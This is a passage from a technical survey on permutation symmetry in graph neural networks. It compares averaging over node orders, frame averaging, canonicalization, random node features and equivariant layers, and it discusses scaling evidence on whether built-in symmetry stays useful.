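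All these guarantees apply to the mean over infinitely many networks. With M networks, an error of order 1/√M remains, and the ensemble requires M training runs and M passes per prediction. Gerken and Kessel found that small ensembles were already close to equivariant, but they tested them on a model of magnetism, pictures of clothing and images of tissue, and did not test relabelled graphs.

A symmetric mean can also be wrong. Before training, for example, it is zero for every graph if the output weights have mean zero.

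### Averaging over every order

Instead of averaging over networks, a designer can average one network's outputs over node orders. For a network f with one output per graph, the average is

f̄(A, X) = (1/n!) Σ f(PAPᵀ, PX), summed over all n! permutation matrices P.

For node outputs, each term also needs a Pᵀ in front to return the outputs to the original order. The average is exactly symmetric because relabelling the input only changes the order of the terms.

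Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues studied this average for sequences in *Janossy Pooling* (2018) and extended it to graphs in *Relational Pooling for Graph Representations* (2019). The method places few restrictions on f, which can be a fully connected network on the flattened matrix. If f is flexible enough, the average can distinguish any two graphs that differ by more than relabelling.

The cost is n! passes. A 20-node graph needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take 77 years at a billion passes per second.

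Restricting f to the first k nodes in each order reduces the computation and keeps the symmetry exact. Many orders then give the same input, so only n!/(n − k)! distinct terms are left to average. For 20 nodes and k = 3, that is 6,840 terms. With k = 1 and a second network applied after the average, this is essentially Deep Sets.

However, f can't detect a pattern involving more than k nodes. In the 2019 paper, Murphy and colleagues applied a graph network to groups of k atoms to predict whether molecules are toxic. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The area was 0.687 for k = 10, 0.755 for k = 20 and 0.794 for the whole molecule. Using k = 10 made the model only 25% faster.

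Averaging can also use fewer terms and remain exact when f is a message-passing network that receives an identifier for each node. The identifiers only need to differ between nodes that would otherwise have the same features. In formic acid, CH₂O₂, the two hydrogens need different identifiers and so do the two oxygens. That leaves 2! × 2! = 4 assignments to average over, instead of 5! = 120.

### Sampling a few orders

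Instead of averaging over every node order, the usual shortcut is to sample random orders, typically one per graph at each training step and several at test time. The sampled average equals the full average in expectation, but any particular sampled average can change when the nodes are relabelled, and two runs on the same graph can give different results. The 2019 paper describes the method as "only approximately invariant".

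Over the 12 matrices for the triangle with a tail, the unit with weights 1 to 6 has a mean output of 14 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. Averaging the output over 100 random node orders reduces the standard deviation to 0.24, and reducing it tenfold again takes 10,000 orders.

Sampling also changes what the network learns. Suppose the correct answer is 14. The full average is then exactly right and has zero squared error, but training on one random order at a time gives an expected squared error of 5.8, the variance of the outputs. Training therefore pushes f itself to give similar outputs for all orders, which Murphy and colleagues describe as implicit regularisation. Training with one order per step is the same as augmentation, and the two methods differ only in the averaging at test time. In Adly's study, augmentation combined with test-time averaging matched built-in symmetry exactly,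 but the average covered the whole group, which had at most 12 elements.

Sampling works well on some small problems. In the 2018 paper, Murphy and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a list in sequence, on random orders of five whole numbers. The network correctly predicted the difference between the largest and smallest numbers 98% of the time with one order at test time and 99% with 20 orders.

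On a larger task, predicting the roles of proteins from their interactions, accuracy improved when the number of sampled orders rose from one to three, and the gains had levelled off by seven. The best LSTM on this task used up to 100 neighbours per node and 20 sampled orders, and scored 0.757. Averaging the neighbours' features, which is exactly invariant to their order, scored 0.767.

Random orders can also give a message-passing network information it lacks. Murphy and colleagues built ten kinds of graph, each with 41 nodes arranged in a ring and four neighbours per node. A graph isomorphism network computed the same output for all of them, so its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. Adding node identifiers from random orders raised its average accuracy to 37.6%, but accuracy ranged from 10% to 53.3% across the five test splits.

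### Choosing a small set of orders

*Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (Puny, Atzmon and colleagues, 2021) shows that averaging can give exact symmetry without covering all n! node orders. The method averages over a frame, a set of orders that a rule selects based on the graph. The rule must be equivariant, meaning that relabelling the graph relabels the selected orders to match. The reordered graphs are then the same however the nodes were originally labelled, so the average output is too.

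A simple rule is to select every order that lists the nodes from fewest edges to most. For the triangle with a tail, the tail comes first, the two corners with two edges each follow in either order, and the node with three edges comes last, so the frame has 2 orders instead of 24. Without node features, both orders give the same matrix however the graph was originally numbered, so the unit with weights 1 to 6 always returns 18.

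Puny and colleagues use a more discriminating rule, based on the graph's Laplacian. This matrix has each node's number of edges on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. For each distinct eigenvalue, they square a node's entries in the corresponding orthonormal eigenvectors and add the squares. These sums don't depend on the labels. The frame contains every order that sorts the nodes by the first sum, then the second, and so on.

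One test of this used EXP, a dataset of graphs with up to 64 nodes whose two classes standard message-passing networks can't separate. A fully connected network received each graph as a list of 4,160 numbers. It reached 100% accuracy when the node orders came from the frame, and 50%, the same as guessing, when they were drawn from all permutations. Training used one sampled order per graph in both cases, so drawing from all permutations amounted to augmentation. This is unusually direct evidence that random relabelling can fail, because the base network was the same in both cases.

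Another test counted the pairs of different graphs that an untrained network failed to separate in GRAPH8c, a dataset of every connected eight-node graph. A graph convolutional network failed on 4,755 pairs and a graph isomorphism network on 386, while the fully connected network with either kind of averaging failed on none. But this count can't detect a lack of symmetry, because a network that is sensitive to node order separates both different graphs and relabelled copies of the same graph.

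Puny and colleagues therefore also measured the invariance error. They relabelled each graph in 50 random ways and averaged the distance between each output and the mean output. Across GRAPH8c, sampling from the frame gave a lower error than sampling from all node orders, even with a single sample.

A frame can still be too large to average over in full, because it contains at least as many orders as the graph has automorphisms. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, calculated that Puny and colleagues' frames contain 2.1 × 10²⁴ orders on average for EXP. Many of these give identical matrices, but 5.8 × 10²¹ distinct ones remain. The program has to average over a sample of the orders instead, which makes the symmetry only approximate. The frame still helps because its orders resemble one another far more than random ones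 do.

### Learning which orders to use

*Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) trains a small graph network to produce the node orders. This network receives the graph plus random noise at each node and computes one score per node. Sorting the nodes by score gives the order in which the main network reads the graph. The two networks train together, using a smooth approximation to sorting so that gradients can pass through the sorting step.

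Relabelling the graph doesn't change the probability of each arrangement, so the expected output is exactly equivariant. A finite sample only approximates this output. The method still needs equivariant layers because the small network has to be equivariant.

On EXP, a fully connected network reached 100% accuracy with the learned orders. Accuracy fell to 79.5% when the noise was fixed at the start of training, and to 50% when it was removed. Kim and colleagues conclude that randomness helps learning. Ties may also have contributed to the drop, since without noise the small network gives the same score to nodes it can't tell apart. The 50% for random orders comes from Puny and colleagues, who trained with one order per graph, whereas the learned version used ten.

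A second task shows that an exact symmetry doesn't guarantee good results. Kim and colleagues used an image transformer to find a hidden pattern in random graphs with 44 to 188 nodes, labelling each node as inside or outside it:

| How the nodes are ordered | Orders averaged | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 77.0% | 81.9% |
| At random | 10 | 83.2% | 84.6% |
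| By Puny and colleagues' frame | 1 | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| By learned scores, no noise | 1 | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| By learned scores, with noise | 10 | 86.0% | 86.7% |

Every frame in this dataset contains exactly one order, so the model with frames was exactly equivariant. It still did worse than the model with random orders, which was only approximately equivariant. Kim and colleagues found that the model with frames had memorised the ordered training graphs instead of learning a rule that generalised to new ones. Standard graph networks scored between 78.3% and 86.2% on the same task.

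How the orders are chosen matters less when there are few of them. Kim and colleagues also predicted the motion of five charged particles, which can be ordered in only 120 ways. Choosing orders and rotations at random gave a mean squared error of 0.00414, close to the 0.00401 of the version that learned how to choose them.

### Putting every graph into one standard order

Canonicalization converts all relabelled copies of a graph into the same standard version. Any network that takes only the standard version as input is exactly invariant and needs one pass. Ma and colleagues show that frames and canonicalization are two descriptions of the same method. The number of orders in a frame equals the number of distinct standard versions times the number of automorphisms. For the triangle with a tail, with nodes sorted by number of edges, that is 1 × 2 = 2.

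If a program could quickly put every graph into a perfect standard order, it could also quickly test whether two graphs are isomorphic, by putting both in that order and comparing their matrices entry by entry. Computer scientists have sought a fast isomorphism test for decades.

Sorting rules that are quick to compute leave ties. In a path of five nodes, the three inner nodes all have two edges, so sorting by number of edges can't separate the middle one from the other two. If the program keeps tied nodes in the order in which they were stored, its output depends on the labels again.

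Some ties are unavoidable. When the nodes have no features, the two tied corners of the triangle are interchangeable, so nothing in the graph determines which comes first. The choice doesn't affect a single output for the whole graph, because both orders give the same matrix. With node outputs, however, the two equivalent nodes could get different answers unless the program averages over both orders.

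Sorting can also make a network's output jump. Suppose that the two corners have features 0.1 and 0.2, the node with three edges has 0.500, and the tail has 0.501. A program sorts the nodes by feature and gives the edges to the unit with weights 1 to 6:

| Feature of the tail | Last two nodes in the order | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | Three-edge node, tail | 13 |
| 0.499 | Tail, three-edge node | 15 |

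A change of 0.002 in one feature swaps two nodes in the sorted order and moves the output from 13 to 15. The jump stays the same size however close the two features are. Adding independent random noise to the features before sorting would make the average output change smoothly, because the probability of each order would change gradually.

A cleverer rule can't always avoid such jumps. Suppose two unconnected nodes have the features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both points rotate half a turn around the origin. The points never meet, so a standard list that changes continuously must keep the same node first throughout. By the end, the nodes have swapped positions, so the list's two entries have swapped too. But the set of points is the same as at the start, so the standard list should also be the same. Any rule that always picks a single order must therefore jump somewhere during the rotation.

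Such jumps may be rare in practice. Puny and colleagues standardise the orientation of objects in space with a similar method, which becomes unstable when two eigenvalues nearly coincide. In 3,000 sets of particles, the smallest gap between eigenvalues was still about one hundredth of the average gap.

A stable, exact order can still be unhelpful if it is unrelated to the task. Murphy and colleagues cite a study in which ordering nodes by a measure of importance gave lower accuracy than ordering them at random.

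The table compares these methods to built-in equivariance. Here m is the number of sampled orders and M is the number of networks in an ensemble.

| Method | Is the symmetry exact? | Passes per prediction | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant layers | Yes, for any weights | 1 | Some designs can't separate certain graphs |
| Augmentation | No | 1 | The network may not learn the task in every order |
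| Augmented ensemble | Only in the limit of many networks | M, after M training runs | The shared average can be symmetric but wrong |
| Average over all orders | Yes | n! | Too slow beyond about ten nodes |
| Average over groups of k nodes | Yes | n!/(n − k)! | Misses patterns that involve more than k nodes |
| Random sample of orders | Only in expectation | m | Outputs vary, and training can fail |
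| Frame averaging | Yes, if it uses the whole frame | From 1 to n! | Frames can be huge, or their orders may not suit new graphs |
| Learned random orders | Only in expectation | m, plus a small equivariant network | Outputs vary between samples |
| Canonicalization | Yes, if it resolves every tie | 1, plus the time to find the order | Ties, sudden jumps or an order unrelated to the task |

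## What exact equivariance rules out

If nothing in a graph distinguishes two nodes, an equivariant network must give them the same output, regardless of its layers or how long it trains. It therefore cannot solve tasks that need different outputs for such nodes.

### Nodes that must tie

The proof takes one line. Suppose that P is an automorphism, so that PAPᵀ = A and PX = X. Then

f(A, X) = f(PAPᵀ, PX) = P f(A, X).

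The first step holds because P doesn't change the inputs, and the second is the definition of equivariance. The output therefore stays the same when P reorders its rows, so any two nodes that P exchanges have equal output rows.

In the triangle with a tail, without node features, swapping nodes 1 and 2 is an automorphism. An equivariant network can distinguish node 3 or node 4 from the other nodes, but it must give nodes 1 and 2 the same output. Different features on nodes 1 and 2 would remove this symmetry, but if the features differ only slightly, a continuous equivariant function still gives the two nodes nearly equal outputs.

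*Orbit-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2024) gives two examples of tasks that need such a choice. One is splitting up a group of identical drones to find a target. The other is changing a molecule to make it dissolve better in fat. Fluroxene has three fluorine atoms on the same carbon. Replacing one with chlorine and another with bromine raises logP, a measure of fat solubility, from 1.7 to 2.4. An equivariant network has to treat all three atoms alike, so it can't propose this change.

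Link prediction can fail for the same reason. The common method scores a pair of nodes by combining their output vectors. In a ring of six nodes without features, a rotation can move any node to any other, so all six vectors are equal. Every pair then gets the same score, whether its nodes are neighbours or on opposite sides of the ring.

Equivariance for pairs doesn't require neighbouring and opposite pairs to get the same score, because no automorphism of the ring turns one into the other. The adjacency matrix, for example, is an equivariant table with different entries for the two. The method loses this information when it reduces each node to a separate vector. One remedy, the labelling trick, marks both nodes of a pair with an extra feature before the network runs. The network can then distinguish nodes 1 and 2, which each have a marked neighbour, from nodes 1 and 4, which don't. The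 marks move with the nodes under relabelling, so the scores remain equivariant, but the network has to run again for each pair.

### Allowing an arbitrary choice

Morris and colleagues relax the definition instead. They call a function orbit-equivariant if relabelling the graph doesn't change the collection of outputs within each set of exchangeable nodes, though the outputs may be assigned to different nodes in that set. On the triangle with a tail, such a function can return 1 for either of the two exchangeable corners and 0 for the other.

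An orbit-equivariant function can still produce different compounds when the atoms are renumbered. The six carbons of a benzene ring are exchangeable, so a function that attaches chlorine to two of them can be orbit-equivariant even if it picks neighbouring carbons under one numbering and opposite carbons under another. This problem doesn't arise with fluroxene, because all three fluorines are bonded to the same carbon.

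In the best of their designs, an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN) runs first. The program then sorts the nodes into sets that look alike, numbers the nodes within each set, and passes each node's state and number through a small fully connected network. Morris and colleagues compared it with four alternatives on 961 small drug molecules. For each atom, the network had to choose whether to keep it or which element to replace it with, in order to make the molecule as insoluble in fat as possible. Two artificial tasks required the network to find the largest set of exchangeable atoms in a molecule and give one or five of them labels of their own. The table shows the percentage of test molecules with every atom right, for this design and three of the alternatives:

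| Network | Drug molecules | One special label | Five special labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 52.4 | 0 | 0 |
| GCN with a number for every node | 66.1 | 20.0 | 66.8 |
| GCN with random features | 63.6 | 0 | 44.9 |
| GCN with numbers within each set | 69.9 | 51.9 | 83.4 |

The zeros for the plain GCN follow from the proof, but equivariance explains only a minority of its errors on the drug molecules. Of the 961 molecules, 156 require a choice between exchangeable atoms, so these ties can account for about 16 of the 48 points that the GCN lost.

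### Two triangles and a ring

Message passing has a further limit that equivariance doesn't impose. No message-passing network, however many layers it has, can distinguish a pair of separate triangles from a six-node ring when the nodes have no features. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours and starts in the same state, so every node receives the same two messages and computes the same new state. This repeats in every round, so the readout receives six copies of the same state from either graph.

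Other invariant functions can distinguish the two triangles from the ring. The entry of A³ in row i and column i counts the three-step walks that start and end at node i. Each node in a triangle has two such walks, one in each direction, so the diagonal entries of A³ for the two triangles add up to 12. In the ring, no three-step walk returns to its start, so the diagonal entries add up to 0. This sum, called the trace, is invariant because relabelling the nodes turns A³ into PA³Pᵀ, which only reorders the diagonal entries.

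A procedure called colour refinement, or the Weisfeiler-Leman test, marks the exact limit of message passing. Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published it in 1968 as a way to check whether two graphs are isomorphic:

1. Give every node the same colour, or a colour that represents its features.
2. Give each node a new colour determined by its old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours.
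3. Repeat until no colour class splits any further.
4. If the two graphs have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are not isomorphic. If the numbers match, the test is inconclusive.

On the triangle with a tail, the first round separates the nodes by their number of edges, into {1, 2}, {3} and {4}, and later rounds change nothing. On the two triangles and the ring, all nodes share one colour in every round.

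A message-passing layer computes each node's new state from the same information that determines its new colour, so two nodes with the same colour always have the same state. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, credit this bound to groups led by Keyulu Xu in 2018 and Christopher Morris in 2019.

The bound rarely matters for random graphs, because colour refinement separates almost all pairs of them (Chen, Chen and Bruna, 2020, *On Graph Neural Networks versus Graph-Augmented MLPs*). Molecules are more regular, and some pairs get identical colours, such as the carbon skeletons of decalin (two six-sided rings that share a side) and bicyclopentyl (two five-sided rings joined by a bond).

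Chen and colleagues also suggest that a network can separate the triangles from the ring by using the matrix min(A², 1), which marks the nodes that each node can reach in exactly two steps. But every row of this matrix adds up to 3 in both graphs, so it can't separate them when all nodes have identical features. Adding a loop at each node before squaring A fixes this, because a node can then reach 3 nodes within two steps in a triangle, counting itself, and 5 in the ring.

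### Storing pairs and triples

Networks can exceed the bound by keeping a state for every pair or triple of nodes, but storing pairs isn't enough on its own. The 15 linear operations on matrices only copy entries or add them up, and in both graphs every row of A contains two 1s and four 0s. Layers that combine these operations with a nonlinear function applied to each entry therefore give the same readout for both graphs.

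Multiplying two tables together separates the triangles from the ring. If A is the adjacency table, the entry of A² for two neighbours counts the neighbours they share, which is 1 in a triangle and 0 in the ring. The provably powerful graph network (PPGN), a later design by Maron and co-workers, adds such multiplications.

*Going Deeper into Permutation-Sensitive Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for a graph with n nodes, the memory for each layer grows with n for message passing, n² for PPGN and n³ for a network that works on triples. For 1,000 nodes, these networks store a thousand, a million and a billion states respectively. The paper also lists results for ZINC, a benchmark for predicting a chemical property of molecules. A graph isomorphism network, which is as powerful as colour refinement, had an average error of 0.387 and took 2.3 seconds per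 pass through the data. PPGN reduced the error to 0.256 but took 335 seconds. The network on triples was supposed to improve accuracy, but it had the largest error, 0.407, and took 286 seconds.

### Random node features

Message passing fails on the triangles and the ring only because the nodes look identical. *What Functions Can Graph Neural Networks Generate?* (Fereydounian, Hassani and Karbasi, 2022) proves that if all nodes have different features, message passing with suitable functions can compute every equivariant function exactly. The networks in the proof pass messages between all pairs of nodes and use the edge weights as inputs.

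A simple way to distinguish nodes is to give each one a random number as an extra feature. In a triangle, each of a node's two neighbours can then pass on the other's number, which shows that the two neighbours are connected. In the ring, they pass on the numbers of nodes further away.

Earlier researchers had proved that random features let message passing approximate invariant functions, but only for restricted kinds of graph, and without fixing a particular architecture. Gonon and colleagues removed most of these restrictions in 2026. Let f be any measurable equivariant function on graphs with a fixed number of nodes, which covers practically every function of interest, including those with sudden jumps. The graphs can have directed edges and any number of features on nodes and edges. For every ε and δ above zero, there is a message-passing network g such that

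Pr( ‖f(A, X) − g(A, X, R)‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R holds the random features and the probability covers the random choice of both the graph and R.

The only condition on R is that it distinguishes all the nodes with high probability. Independent random numbers between 0 and 1 meet this condition. If we divide the interval into 10,000 equal parts, the numbers for any two nodes fall in the same part with probability 1/10,000. Ten nodes form 45 pairs, so all ten numbers fall in different parts with a probability of at least 99.55%.

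In Gonon and colleagues' network, each node receives a sum over its neighbours and a sum over the whole graph. If the nodes' random numbers are distinct, the second sum can encode the entire graph, and a fully connected network can compute the answer from it. But this network has to learn that the answer doesn't depend on the random numbers, much as an ordinary fully connected network has to learn that it doesn't depend on the node order. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them.

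As with GREG's graph network, equivariance holds only in expectation. Even that requires the draws to be independent of the graph and to come from a distribution that reordering doesn't change. Gonon and colleagues suggest averaging the outputs over several draws, and prove that the averaged network can still approximate any measurable equivariant function.

Random numbers can also break ties in a single run. A network can choose between nodes 1 and 2 of the triangle with a tail by comparing their random numbers, and each node is chosen half the time. In practice this can be hard to learn, since the GCN with random features solved none of the test molecules with one special label.

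### What random features cost in accuracy

Random features can badly reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. In *Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally*, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested them on eight node classification datasets, with tasks such as sorting scientific papers by topic. Adding random features lowered average accuracy from 75% to 43%. On Cora, a network of papers, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 20.1%, which is below the roughly 30% from always guessing the most common topic. Each paper in Cora already has features based on its words, so the random numbers could add little useful information.

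The two networks also differed in architecture. The one without random features was a version of Wang and Zhang's design with the noise set to zero, while the other was a standard message-passing network. That difference seems unlikely to explain a drop of 67 points.

They explain the loss through sample complexity, the number of examples needed for learning. A network that receives the same graph with different noise may treat it as a different input each time. Their upper bound on the number of examples is therefore proportional to the number of small regions needed to cover all possible noise values.

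They fix this by adding another symmetry. Each node receives C random numbers instead of one, and the network treats the C lists of numbers as an unordered set. This divides the number of regions by C!, which is 40,320 for C = 8. The network averaged 76% on the eight datasets, about one point more than the version without noise.

Where message passing can't do the task, random features help much more. Wang and Zhang measured an error of 0.181 for counting four-node cycles without random features, 0.012 with ordinary random features and 0.005 with their own design. In predicting drug interactions, their design scored 77.6%, compared with 24.8% without random features and 23.1% with ordinary ones. Random features therefore make most sense when nodes look alike and the answer depends on how their neighbours connect.

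### Reading neighbours in order

A graph network can also gain expressive power by giving up exact invariance in its aggregator. A sum treats each neighbour separately, but a recurrent network can compare each neighbour with the one before it and, if the states contain enough information, detect whether the two are connected.

Huang, Wang and colleagues arrange a node's neighbours in a few different rings, chosen so that every pair of neighbours appears side by side at least once. Seven neighbours form 21 pairs and each ring covers 7, so three rings are enough. A recurrent network reads each ring in both directions, which takes 6 sequences instead of the 7! = 5,040 possible orders, and the layer sums the outputs. The rings cover the same pairs however the neighbours are numbered, but which longer sequences appear still depends on the numbering, so the layer is only approximately invariant.

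On random graphs, this network counted the triangles at each node with an average error of 0.019, compared with 0.219 for a graph isomorphism network. Its error on ZINC was 0.282, between those of the graph isomorphism network and PPGN, and it took 7 seconds per pass. Its gains on social networks were small. On a dataset of film collaborations, it scored 76.8%, compared with 75.1% for the graph isomorphism network, but this difference was smaller than the variation in scores between test splits.

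The proof that the network can count triangles assumes the nodes are distinguishable. Without features, the network can't tell the two triangles from the ring either, because a list of two identical states is the same in both orders.

### Generating graphs

Some networks generate graphs, for example to propose new molecules. Such a generator is permutation invariant if it assigns the same probability to every matrix that describes the same graph: p(PAPᵀ) = p(A).

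Training data usually contain only one matrix per graph. *SwinGNN* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows that an invariant generator can't match such data. For the triangle with a tail, it must give each of the 12 matrices the same probability, at most 1/12, even if only one is in the training set. A graph with n nodes can have up to n! matrices, so the limit can be as low as 1/n!. A generator without the constraint can put all its probability on the matrix it was trained on.

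Yan and colleagues argue that the extra matrices make training harder for diffusion models. These models learn to remove random noise added to the training matrices, then generate new graphs by starting from pure noise. An equivariant network that can clean up one matrix can clean up all its relabelled copies, so the number of matrices alone doesn't prove the point. But the network also has to produce just one of them. When the noise is strong, a model trained on a single matrix can return that matrix. For the equivariant network, all 12 matrices fit about equally well, and the estimate with the lowest squared error is their average, in which every possible edge has the value 2/3.

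They tested this on ten graphs of 16 nodes each, where every node in a graph has the same number of edges. The score was the share of generated graphs that matched one of the ten up to relabelling. Two invariant models, DiGress and a version of PPGN, failed to reach high scores. Adding a code for each node's position in the list breaks the symmetry. PPGN with this code and SwinGNN, the researchers' own design, did very well when the training data contained few node orders of each graph, but much worse as the number of orders rose towards 500.

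Adding position codes to PPGN changes little besides the symmetry, so comparing results with and without them gives fairly direct evidence of the symmetry's effect. But the score rewards memorising, since a program that stored the ten matrices and returned one at random would get full marks. Yan and colleagues also report that SwinGNN beat earlier generators on most measures for proteins and molecules, but it differs from them in architecture and training methods as well as symmetry.

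A graph generator can have an invariant output distribution even if its network isn't invariant. Yan and colleagues prove that relabelling the nodes of each generated graph uniformly at random makes the final distribution exactly invariant. A fixed relabelling followed by a uniformly random one is still uniformly random, so every adjacency matrix of the same graph becomes equally likely. The random relabelling takes almost no computation and doesn't change which graph the model produced.

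Predictors can't use this shortcut because they have to handle whatever node order their input comes in, while a generator can output a graph in any order. Calculating the probability of a particular graph still takes a lot of computation, because it means adding up the probabilities of up to n! adjacency matrices.

Equivariance can also hinder a generator that works from a given graph. DSL Lab cites DiffAlign (2025), which predicts the ingredients for making a product molecule and improved on earlier results by dropping full equivariance. Much of the product reappears in the ingredients, so the model has to copy that part. An equivariant denoiser that starts from pure noise has no information about which output node should match which atom of the product.

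### When labels carry information

In some datasets, a node label identifies the same object in every sample. Node 7 may be the same traffic sensor every day, or the same brain region in every scan. Treating two sensors as interchangeable then assumes an active symmetry, which may not hold.

One option is to give each node its identity as a feature. Fereydounian and colleagues prove that message passing can then compute any function of the graph, including the distance to node 1. This removes the restriction, but the network also loses the saving in data that the restriction provided.

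In *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks*, Huang and colleagues look for something in between. They keep the graph fixed and require the layers to commute only with a chosen group of relabellings. For linear regression with one number per node, they extend Elesedy and Zaidi's formula to cases where the chosen symmetry is wrong. After averaging over the group, the expected test error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

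σ² q / (m − n − 1) + s² B.

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, s² is the variance of the inputs, m is the number of examples, and q is the number of weights the group leaves free. B is the sum of the squared entries of the part of the correct weight matrix that averaging removes. A larger group lowers q but can raise B.

Suppose that the graph is always the triangle with a tail, that the correct layer adds up each node's neighbours, and that σ² = s² = 1:

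| Nodes treated as exchangeable | Free weights (q) | Error from wrong symmetry (B) | Total, 8 examples | Total, 35 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 5.33 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 2 (the automorphisms) | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| All four | 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 2.73 |

With 8 examples, it helps to treat all three corners of the triangle as exchangeable, although node 3 also has the tail. With 35 examples, noise matters less, and only the exact symmetry is worth keeping.

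Real graphs have few automorphisms, so enforcing only their exact symmetries helps little. Huang and colleagues therefore cluster the nodes and use the symmetries of the simplified graph. They tested this on filling in missing parts of images, predicting traffic flow and estimating human poses. They found that the best symmetry group can be larger than the graph's automorphism group but smaller than the group of all relabellings.

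## Whether scale makes built-in symmetry unnecessary

In Huang and colleagues' formula, the error from free weights falls towards zero as the number of examples grows, so a large enough dataset might teach an ordinary network whatever symmetry it needs. Several research groups have dropped a built-in symmetry for this reason, nearly always rotation. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms and leaves its energy unchanged. Reordering the atoms is a separate symmetry, and most of the groups' models still have it built in.

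### Models without built-in rotation symmetry

Research on image networks supports the idea that scale can replace built-in symmetry. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that model size, the amount of data and the training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does. But the learned symmetry was weaker on test images than on training images, whatever the type of model.

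AlphaFold 3, which predicts the joint structure of proteins and other molecules, is the best-known example of a model that dropped a built-in symmetry. Its predecessor placed atoms with a module equivariant to rotation. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced this module with a diffusion model that works on raw coordinates. They found that the architecture didn't need equivariance to rotating or shifting the whole molecule. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* explains that the program instead rotates and shifts its input at random, both in training and in use.

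AlphaFold 3 beat specialised tools on almost every type of molecular complex, but its designers changed much of the architecture and training at the same time, so its accuracy can't be used to isolate the effect of dropping the symmetry. It is also an imperfect test of node order, because the amino acids in a protein have a real order along the chain. Identical copies of a chain have no such order, so the training program reorders the copies in the known structure to match the prediction before computing the accuracy measures used to train the model's confidence estimates.

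Better comparisons come from interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a 730-million-parameter network that has to learn rotation symmetry from data. On Matbench Discovery, a test of how well models identify stable crystals, PET had an F1 score of 0.924 and the best equivariant model, eSEN, had 0.925, where 1 is perfect. Bigi and colleagues averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations, but this significantly affected only the measure of how accurately it positioned atoms.

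On SPICE, a dataset of small molecules, a smaller PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. It trained for three times as many epochs, but each epoch took less compute, and the researchers estimate that the total was about the same. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) uses random rotations in the same way to train PET on targets that rotate with the molecule.

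A learned symmetry is only approximate, and the errors sometimes change the result. In one crystal form of titanium, the arrangement of atoms is unstable, but the forces on them cancel by symmetry. An exactly equivariant model therefore leaves the crystal as it is. PET's small errors push the atoms off balance, and the crystal relaxes into a different form. This can be useful for finding a stable structure, but it can cause errors in an automated program that relies on the original symmetry.

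Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, also removed the graph. They trained a billion-parameter transformer on atom types and coordinates, and compared it with a 6-million-parameter eSEN trained on the same 4 million structures with similar compute. The transformer's energy error was 9% lower (118 against 130 meV), but its force error was 41% higher (18.4 against 13.0 meV/Å). When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated almost exactly with it (average cosine similarity above 0.99).

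*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) tested more directly whether built-in geometry becomes less useful as data grows. With 4 million training structures, built-in geometric encodings improved accuracy. With 102 million, medium-sized models did about as well or slightly better without them. Attention between all pairs of atoms helped at both scales.

### Scaling laws that favour symmetry

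A model can reach a good score without symmetry and still waste compute. To measure the waste, researchers train models at many sizes and fit a power law,

L = F / C^γ,

where L is the test loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and F and γ are fitted constants. A built-in symmetry that lowers F gives a constant advantage, while one that raises γ gives an advantage that grows with scale.

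Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with one that had built-in equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts. Both predicted how colliding rigid objects would move. The equivariant model's loss was about half as large across training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. With the fitted exponent of 0.268, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

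The equivariant model's exponent was slightly lower, at 0.236. The two fitted curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but the uncertainty intervals for the exponents overlap, so the data don't show that the curves ever meet. A more immediate problem is that two models with the same nominal number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, partly because the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. This slowdown could cancel most of a 13-fold saving.

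Brehmer and colleagues also varied the amount of data while keeping compute fixed. The equivariant model outperformed the ordinary transformer by a much wider margin on small datasets, but the transformer matched it when trained on randomly transformed copies of the data for thousands of passes.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows. They trained four message-passing networks on up to 34 million molecules. The last column follows from the exponents:

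| Network | Rotation symmetry | Exponent γ | Extra compute to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | Learned | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN, which uses vectors | Built in | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles | Built in | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN, which uses more detailed directional features | Built in | 0.403 | 6 times |

Adding five randomly rotated copies of each molecule to the plain network's training made each step use six times as much compute and left the exponent unchanged. This is the strongest evidence that scale doesn't remove the need for built-in symmetry.

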